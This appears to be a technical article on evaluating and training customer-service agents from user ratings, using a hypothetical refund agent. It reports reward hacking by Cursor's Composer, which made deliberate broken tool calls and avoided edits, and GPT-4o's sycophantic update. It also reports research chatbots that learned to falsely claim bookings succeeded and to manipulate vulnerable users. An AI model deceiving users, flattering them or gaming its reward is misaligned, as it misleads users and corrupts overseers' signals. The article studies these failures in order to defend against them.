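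Grading also changed what people wanted. In a separate study, nine practitioners used EvalGen to check a model that extracted names of people and organisations from tweets. Two initially gave a thumbs-down to any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided that it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion or wanted to add new ones while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to stay consistent with earlier grades.

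The shop's reviewers could have the same experience. They might start with the rule that the agent must refund damaged goods within 60 days, then grade a case in which the customer refuses to send a photo of the damage. If they change the rule, they need to regrade the earlier cases before using them to choose a judge.

The participants in this study were developers who could see everything they were grading. Customers can't see hidden failures, so their thumbs are less suitable for choosing a judge to detect them. Of the 125 rated runs with a false promise, 85 have a thumbs-up. A judge that correctly flagged all 125 would disagree with the customer on 68% of them, and EvalGen's method would rank it below a judge that missed those 85. The shop should use audit labels to choose judges for such patterns.

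Ratings remain useful for finding cases to examine. Langfuse suggests comparing the judge with users' ratings and sending cases where they disagree to an expert. If a customer liked one of the refund agent's runs but the judge flagged it, the run may well contain a hidden failure.

### Repairing the cause instead of the symptom

Three systems from 2026 automate much of the work of getting from a group of failures to a repair. STRACE aims to change the part of the agent that caused the failure, which may not be the part where the failure became visible.

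A language model first reads the agent's code and maps which parts supply data to others or decide what runs next. The system then groups failed traces by severity and by recurring sequences of calls, such as loops, and selects a few from each group. It works backwards from the visible failure in each selected trace and removes steps that could not have influenced that failure. A model then identifies the part of the agent where the run first went wrong, turns similar cases into a general rule and adds the rule to that part's prompt.

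In one experiment, STRACE traced 12 of 25 failures to an earlier part of the agent than the one where they appeared. In one run, the agent kept calling the same repair tool until it ran out of time. The mistake was an earlier decision to send the problem to that tool.

STRACE raised the success rate on VeruSAGE-Bench, where agents prove that software is correct, from 42.5% to 58.5%. The best alternative reached 47.2%. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the rate rose from 10.8% to 23.7%. The agents ran on older models, o4-mini and GPT-4o, so a current agent might have less room to improve.

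Tracing failures to their cause may explain only a small part of the gain. Chang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one component. The full system solved 56% of tasks, while a version that examined only the step where the failure appeared solved 54%. When the system did not select representative failures, the success rate fell to 46% and the cost nearly tripled. Choosing which failures to learn from therefore seems to have mattered more than tracing them to their cause.

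### Setting the limits of a repair

A repair can also fail by applying too widely, as when the agent starts refunding every late return. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* presents Forge, a system that revises an agent's prompt after failures and generates new practice cases to show where the correction applies. It creates four kinds of case for each recurring failure. For the damaged-goods pattern, they might look like this:

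| Kind of case | Example for the refund agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the correction applies in a new setting | A lamp arrived broken 40 days ago. | Refund |
| Negative: the correction would be wrong | A customer no longer wants a coat that arrived 45 days ago. | Refuse |
| Boundary: one detail changes the answer | The broken lamp arrived 61 days ago. | Refuse |
| Stress: irrelevant details are added | A customer mentions three late orders, one of which arrived broken 40 days ago. | Refund that order only |

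A separate model with access to the task's tools rejects cases that have a wrong answer or do not test the intended failure. In four benchmarks, 234 of 270 proposed cases passed.

Forge raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 55.7 to 72.2, compared with 67.3 for the best competing method. Revising the prompt without new cases gave 64.2, while adding cases based on randomly chosen examples gave 62.4, so extra data did not help by itself. Basing the cases on recurring failures raised the score to 68.2, and using the four kinds of case raised it further to 72.2.

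The researchers also added the cases to the model's training data, and its scores on three benchmarks were 4 to 8 points higher than after training on the original data alone.

### Retraining without losing what worked

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains small, specialised models from their failures. It receives stored runs with a pass or fail verdict and a corrected answer. It groups the failures and separates those that training could fix from those with another cause, such as a badly written prompt. Before retraining, it tests the model on new inputs to confirm each weakness.

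The training data combines corrected failures with similar inputs that need a different answer. If the model was previously trained for a specific task, the system also includes some examples from that training so that the model does not forget them. By default, the system accepts a new model only if it scores at least 96% on the past failures and makes at most two mistakes on a sample of cases that the old model got right.

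One test used a model that sorts customers' requests into 30 categories. The original model classified 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly (84.9%). After training on 1,254 examples, the new model correctly classified 450 of the 453 requests the original had gotten wrong (99.3%). It also correctly classified 197 of 198 sampled requests the original had gotten right.

Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all requests and the second covers only past failures. The training data also included corrected versions of those failures, so the result shows that the model learned the corrections but gives little evidence of how it would handle new requests.

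The system then added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining errors. The score fell to 98.5%, so the system restored the previous version. A few examples added to fix errors can cause more errors than they fix, so each new version needs a fresh test.

Another experiment is closer to learning from unreliable feedback. The researchers gave a model mathematics problems and increased the share that had been corrupted to make them harmful to learn from, from 15% to 40%. Ordinary retraining on all the data, including some wrong corrections, reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 64.7%. Pioneer Agent filtered the data and raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.2%. The comparison favoured Pioneer Agent because it could return to an earlier version after a bad result, while ordinary retraining could not.

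When every example had a correct label, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2% and ordinary retraining scored about 64%. Training on only the clean problems scored 71.2%, so leaving out the corrupted problems provided most of the benefit.

### What the three systems assume

Pioneer Agent used verdicts from automatic judges or from comparisons with known answers, while Forge and STRACE used benchmark results. None of them learned from users' ratings. If the shop gave these systems its thumbs-down runs without review, they would treat 440 successes as failures and receive only 40 of the 5,000 false promises.

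Their results therefore apply to the stage after the shop has confirmed its failures. They provide evidence that grouped failures can guide repairs, but they do not show that raw ratings would work as well or that customers would notice the improvement.

### Confirming the repair after release

Suppose the shop releases a repair for false promises, and the number of thumbs-down runs with a false promise falls from 40 to 30 the next month. The chance variation in such a count is roughly its square root, so the standard error of the difference is √(40 + 30), or 8.4. If nothing had changed, a difference of 10 or more in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The count would have to fall to 24 for the drop to be statistically significant.

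The shop also has to divide the number of thumbs-down ratings by the number of runs. If thumbs-down ratings fell from 40 to 30 while runs fell from 100,000 to 75,000, the rate would be unchanged.

Only the share of all runs that the judge flags can confirm this fix. If the repair reduces the true failure rate from 5% to 1%, that share will fall from 6.85% to about 3.8%, and most of the remaining flags will be false alarms.

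The shop has to use the same judge before and after the repair. If it switched to a version of the judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 3%, the flagged share would fall to 4.95% even if the agent had not improved. Using the old error rates, the shop would calculate a true rate of 2.5% and conclude that the repair had halved the rate. If it must replace the judge, it should also run the new one on the stored traces from before the repair.

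Comparing one month with the next can still mislead. False promises follow rejected payments, so they would become rarer if the payment company rejected fewer payments, even if the repair did nothing. The shop can avoid this by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version during the same period. It should assign customers rather than runs, so that nobody switches between versions.

Random assignment also makes the judge's errors easier to handle. If the judge has the same hit rate h and false-alarm rate f for both versions, then

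difference in true rates = difference in flagged rates / (h − f).

The false-alarm rate adds the same amount to both sides, so it no longer needs to be subtracted separately. This removes most of the uncertainty it caused in the earlier estimate. Here the difference is (6.85 − 3.77) / 0.77, or 4 percentage points.

Keeping the old version for half the customers knowingly exposes them to false promises, so the test should be short. Two days would provide about 3,300 runs per version, enough to measure the difference in flagged rates to within about 1.1 percentage points. The shop can then use its payment records to find and pay anyone who received a false promise.

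### When the fault returns under another name

A repair may change the agent's wording without changing what it does. If the new prompt forbids "I have refunded you", the agent may write "your refund is being processed" when there is no payment to process. A judge that looks for the old wording would miss the new claim, and its hit rate would differ between the two versions. Reviewers should therefore label a new sample of flagged and unflagged runs from each version.

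The agent may also replace one fault with another. It could stop making false promises by refusing refunds or by sending every difficult case to a human. The shop should track refusals, transfers to staff and the overall failure rate, as well as the failure pattern it repaired.

Forge's experiments show that the mix of failures can change considerably as a prompt improves. Between the first and last rounds of generating new cases, the number of distinct failure types fell from 21 to 10 on one benchmark and rose from 5 to 12 on another.

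A random audit can show whether the agent fails less often overall, but only if it is large enough. If the repair removes 4 percentage points of failures and creates no new ones, the failure rate falls from 12% to 8%. With 400 audited runs from each version, the margin of error on that difference is also about 4 points. The shop would need to audit roughly 900 runs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

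## What happens when ratings are used as training reward

The repairs so far start from failures that someone has confirmed. An operator can also skip this step and train the agent to get better ratings. For the refund agent, this would mean training on all 3,800 clicks, including the 440 thumbs-down on successful runs and the 85 thumbs-up on false promises.

The operator can do this through a reward model, or train the agent directly on single replies with a good or bad label.

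### Predicting the reaction

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta used for its Meta AI chatbot. Users could react to a reply with a heart, and about 0.1% of replies got one. The team collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. At the original rate, a model could have been right about 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart.

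For each example, the reward model gives a probability p of a heart. Training reduces its average loss,

−[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)].

When a user gives a heart, the loss is 2.3 if the model predicted a 10% chance of one and 0.1 if it predicted 90%.

To train the chatbot, the team had it write four replies to each prompt and made the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty limited how much the chatbot could differ from its original version. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts.

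| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness and safety scores |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly less helpful, less safe |
| 0.3 | +28% | Clearly less helpful, less safe |

The most obvious change was a more positive and bubbly tone. When training optimized too strongly for heart reactions, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety score to offset these low scores.

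The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But a heart mostly reflects a pleasant tone, and Han and colleagues advise against using the score without separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

A reward model for the refund agent could also predict ratings accurately and still be harmful. Among the runs that customers rated, 86% of successes got a thumbs-up, compared with 68% of hidden failures and 6% of visible ones. If the payment system rejected a refund, a reward model that had learned these rates would score a reply that admitted the problem at about 0.06 and one that falsely promised the refund at about 0.68.

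### Training on single ratings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train without a reward model, needs pairs of replies to the same request, with the better one labelled. Customers of the refund agent each rate a single reply, so the shop has no pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label for whether each reply was desirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

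For a request x and a reply y, the loss is

loss = λ_y − v(x, y),

where

- v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the reply has a thumbs-up;
- v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it has a thumbs-down.

The terms mean the following:

- r is log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which compares the probability of the reply under the model in training, π_θ, with its probability under the original model, π_ref. It is zero if training has not changed that probability and positive if training has raised it.
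- z₀ is the reference point. It is the average of r over the replies that the model in training would write itself, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Once r is far above or below z₀, moving it further changes v very little.
- β sets how quickly this flattening happens. A value of 0.1 works well in most cases.
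- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable replies, and both are 1 by default. λ_y is whichever of them applies, and it only keeps the loss from going below zero.

Training reduces the average loss, which raises r for replies with a thumbs-up and lowers it for those with a thumbs-down. The reference point, z₀, discourages general drift, because if the model makes a good reply more likely that way, z₀ rises along with r and the loss does not improve. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching requests with replies to other requests in the same batch.

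Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, although it used less information about each reply. It still beat DPO on one model after they removed 90% of the desirable examples. But they made their training data by splitting preference pairs into single replies, so the results do not show how well KTO would work with ratings from a live product.

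### What one wrong label does

Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses to take back the coat after 45 days, and the customer gives a thumbs-down. At the start of training, r and z₀ are both zero, so v is σ(0), or 0.5, and the loss is also 0.5. How strongly the example pushes on r depends on the slope of the loss, which is

β · σ · (1 − σ) = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025.

A thumbs-up on the same refusal would have an equal and opposite effect, so one wrong thumbs-down cancels one correct thumbs-up. If six out of ten customers dislike being refused, training at first makes the refusal less likely, even if all ten refusals were right.

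The effect of this wrong thumbs-down changes as the model learns. The table shows the effect after other examples have made a 100-token refusal more likely. For simplicity, z₀ is kept at zero.

| Increase in each token's probability | r | Loss | Push from the wrong label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0250 |
| 22% | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0105 |
| 65% | 50 | 0.99 | 0.0007 |

The loss rises because the label contradicts what the model has learned, but the resulting update to the model is close to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the update becomes this small whenever r moves far enough from the reference point, under a mild technical condition. KTO can therefore ignore some mislabelled examples, as well as correct labels that are hard to learn from. If the refund agent has already learned that promises please customers, the occasional thumbs-down from someone who checked their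 bank account would have little effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weighting the ratings so that the thumbs-up have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the thumbs-down. The shop has 2,760 thumbs-up and 1,040 thumbs-down, so if each thumbs-up has a weight of 1, each thumbs-down should have a weight of about 1.8 to 2.7. One unfair thumbs-down would then count as much as two or three deserved thumbs-up.

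The weight given to each thumbs-down could decide whether training encourages false promises, which received 85 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down from customers. With equal weights, the thumbs-up outweigh the thumbs-down. If each thumbs-down counts twice, the totals are 85 and 80. At the top of the recommended range, the thumbs-down outweigh the thumbs-up, but the 440 unfair thumbs-down on successful runs also do more damage.

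### Correcting for wrong labels

Several variants of DPO try to allow for labelling errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, which assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being the wrong way round. If L is the ordinary DPO loss, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · L(labels as given) − ε · L(labels reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε at 15%, this is 1.21 times the ordinary loss minus 0.21 times the loss with the labels reversed. At 50%, the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information.

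About 15% of the refund agent's ratings are wrong overall, but 68% are wrong for hidden failures. If the shop had pairs with the same kind of errors and set ε to 15%, the correction would multiply every label's effect on the agent by about 1.4 at the start of training. Since most of the labels on false promises are wrong, the agent would more quickly learn to make such promises.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) shows the same weakness in an experiment on a small model, with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers reversed some labels according to reply length, so that the data wrongly favoured short replies. Once they had reversed 20% or more, Dr.DPO, a method that explicitly models label noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which makes no assumption about the noise, declined more gradually.

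Another approach is to find the wrong labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, which accurately detected mislabelled examples in controlled datasets. Removing the suspected errors from widely used datasets also improved the results of several training methods. A shop could use such a tool to choose which ratings to review, but the tool, like the Dawid-Skene method, might miss errors that most customers share. These methods also need preference pairs, which thumbs ratings do not provide.

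### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The training reward for the update included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

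OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things.

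Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases, memory also made the effects worse. It is unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was, because the first account presents them as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second calls them an additional signal in this update.

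OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The model generally did well on the offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of the offline tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up could be expected to do well on thumbs ratings, so the result was weak evidence that its answers had improved.

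Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if A/B test results looked good.

OpenAI still described the ratings as "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a short time in 2023, called the company's way of training on user feedback misguided and predicted more failures of the same kind.

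The disagreement is partly about whether ratings remain useful once a model trains on them. The refund agent's thumbs-down ratings are good evidence of failure, which supports OpenAI's view. But users mostly give them for failures they can see, so if training turns visible failures into hidden ones, the ratings will become more positive but less informative.

OpenAI's accounts do not settle the question, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no test without the thumbs in either account. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence because Meta varied only the weight on hearts. A low weight did limited damage and a higher one did more. This suggests that the risk depends on the reward's weight, although it does not show that any weight is safe.

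### Learning to lie about a booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when some users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training with KTO, the new version talked to more users and collected more ratings.

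In one setting, much like the refund agent's, a user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. Over a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it discouraged the user from travelling, or carried on as if it had never tried to book anything.

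The researchers also tested whether a few such users are enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour. In therapy-like conversations, 98% of users gave sensible ratings, while the other 2% were easily influenced and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged harmful habits. The chatbot could recognise the 2% from background information in the conversation. It learned to encourage harmful habits only in those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

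Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

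All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings do not represent those of typical people in every setting. Outside the 2% experiment and its variations, every user rewarded the bad behaviour in the relevant situation. That is unrealistic for therapy but less so for bookings, where the error is hidden from every customer. The same problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are also old and fairly small.

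### Training every night on users' reactions

An agent that keeps learning after release can compound its own mistakes. Kongsilp (2026) simulated this in *Learning through Discernment*, using very small Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 1.7 billion parameters. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, called "lives", for up to a year each.

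Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a suitable product. Users reacted in words instead of giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some reacted plainly to the outcome, while others were more realistic and could be vague or polite about a failure. Kongsilp varied who chose the attempts to learn from. In one method, a separate small model chose them using the user's request and reaction, without access to the result. The table shows average scores on 50 other shopping tasks, where an untrained agent scored about 13 out of 100.

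| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Simulated users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---:|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 |
| The agent itself | Plain | 27 |
| The agent, given the user's words | Plain | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14 |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain | 40 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 23 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45 |

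Agents that judged their own work improved for about a week and then got worse. Five of them, which also read the user's words, continued for a full year and ended with an average score of 5, compared with 61 for the one agent that trained on true outcomes for a year.

The second version of the reader failed because it scored polite reactions as successes. In one case, the agent bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the reader gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five lives with this reader trained on such failures on their first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, because they had mostly stopped buying anything. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

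The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. This reduced the share of polite complaints and give-ups it counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for agents that trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few examples caused the decline.

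Reading the user correctly did not help when the user was mistaken about whether the agent had succeeded. Kongsilp also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark where customers cannot see whether the agent changed their booking or order correctly. Many customers sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed, so 80% of the attempts the agents learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger agents' success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

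Training on bad examples may explain only part of that drop. Larger agents trained on true outcomes also got worse, from 23% to 13%, as they improved at airline tasks but declined on others. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. Among the smaller agents, those trained on customer ratings ended slightly higher than those trained on true outcomes, at 15% compared with 13%.

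Across 97 WebShop lives, agents tended to score lower on day 14 when failures made up a larger share of the attempts they learned from (correlation −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, since an agent that has already collapsed can only produce failures to learn from. The correlation was −0.61 without the lives that trained on true outcomes.

The first night is better evidence because all the agents started from about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted any attempt and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

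These results may not carry over to a large agent in a real shop. The users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop. The third reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the mistake that had misled the second reader. The agents also learned something simple in WebShop. When trained on true outcomes, they went from buying something on 19% of tasks to 99%, but their purchases did not get better. An agent that learns from a handful of attempts a night is also far more sensitive to one bad example than one that trains on thousands, though a large agent would still be vulnerable to errors that most of its users make.

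### Cursor's coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how real users respond to it. The company turns these interactions into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to check that it has not got worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. The account describes implicit feedback and does not mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

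Cursor reports that, in an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and developers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both changes are small, and the company gives no margins of error. The increase in kept edits is more convincing, because a developer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to run it. Fewer complaints could also mean that problems became harder to notice.

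Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. One took advantage of Cursor leaving examples with incorrect tool calls out of training. When Composer was likely to fail a task, it made a broken call on purpose to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. The shop could make the same mistake if it excluded every run with a payment error from training.

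The second problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question and writing no code, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up model for its AI characters had the opposite bias and favoured long answers over questions. A detail of the reward can therefore affect how often an agent asks for clarification, even if nobody intended it to.

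Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks, because people who need working code will complain. This is reasonable for code that developers run within the hour, but less reassuring for a refund that takes a week to arrive, because the user may rate the agent before knowing whether the money came.

### Malicious ratings

Some people may rate dishonestly to change how an agent behaves, and a small number of ratings can alter a trained model. The shop therefore needs to protect its ratings before using any as a reward. Most of these protections also help against honest mistakes.

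Limiting how many ratings count from each account keeps one person from having too much influence. If one account gave 100 of the 1,040 thumbs-down, or about 10%, counting at most three per account each month would cut its share to 0.3%. Someone could get around the limit by opening many accounts, so the shop should also accept ratings only from customers with a real order. Checking each person's rating history can also help, as it did in the experiment with trolls described earlier.

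Duplicate detection software can flag identical comments or a sudden burst of ratings on one kind of reply. The embeddings the shop uses to find failure patterns can also find comments with the same meaning in different words. But a real fault produces similar complaints too. If the payment system breaks down, hundreds of customers may write almost the same thing within an hour. The shop should therefore keep flagged ratings out of training until someone has reviewed them, rather than delete them.

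Reviewing ratings before training is the most thorough protection, because it catches honest errors as well as dishonest ones. At five minutes per run, checking all 3,800 ratings would take about 317 hours a month. The shop could instead review 500 runs, which would take about 42 hours, and train only on those. Software can do part of the review, since it could find the 85 false promises that got a thumbs-up just by checking the payment records.

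Finally, the shop needs held-out tests, which use cases that never enter the training data. These should measure what the ratings do not reward, such as correct refusals and honest reports of failed payments. The shop should test each important group of customers and type of request separately, because an overall average can hide a serious failure. If training taught the agent to fail every customer in a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of the total, its overall failure rate would rise from 12% to just under 14%, and an audit of 400 random runs would probably miss that increase. The shop should also keep the previous version of the agent ready to restore.
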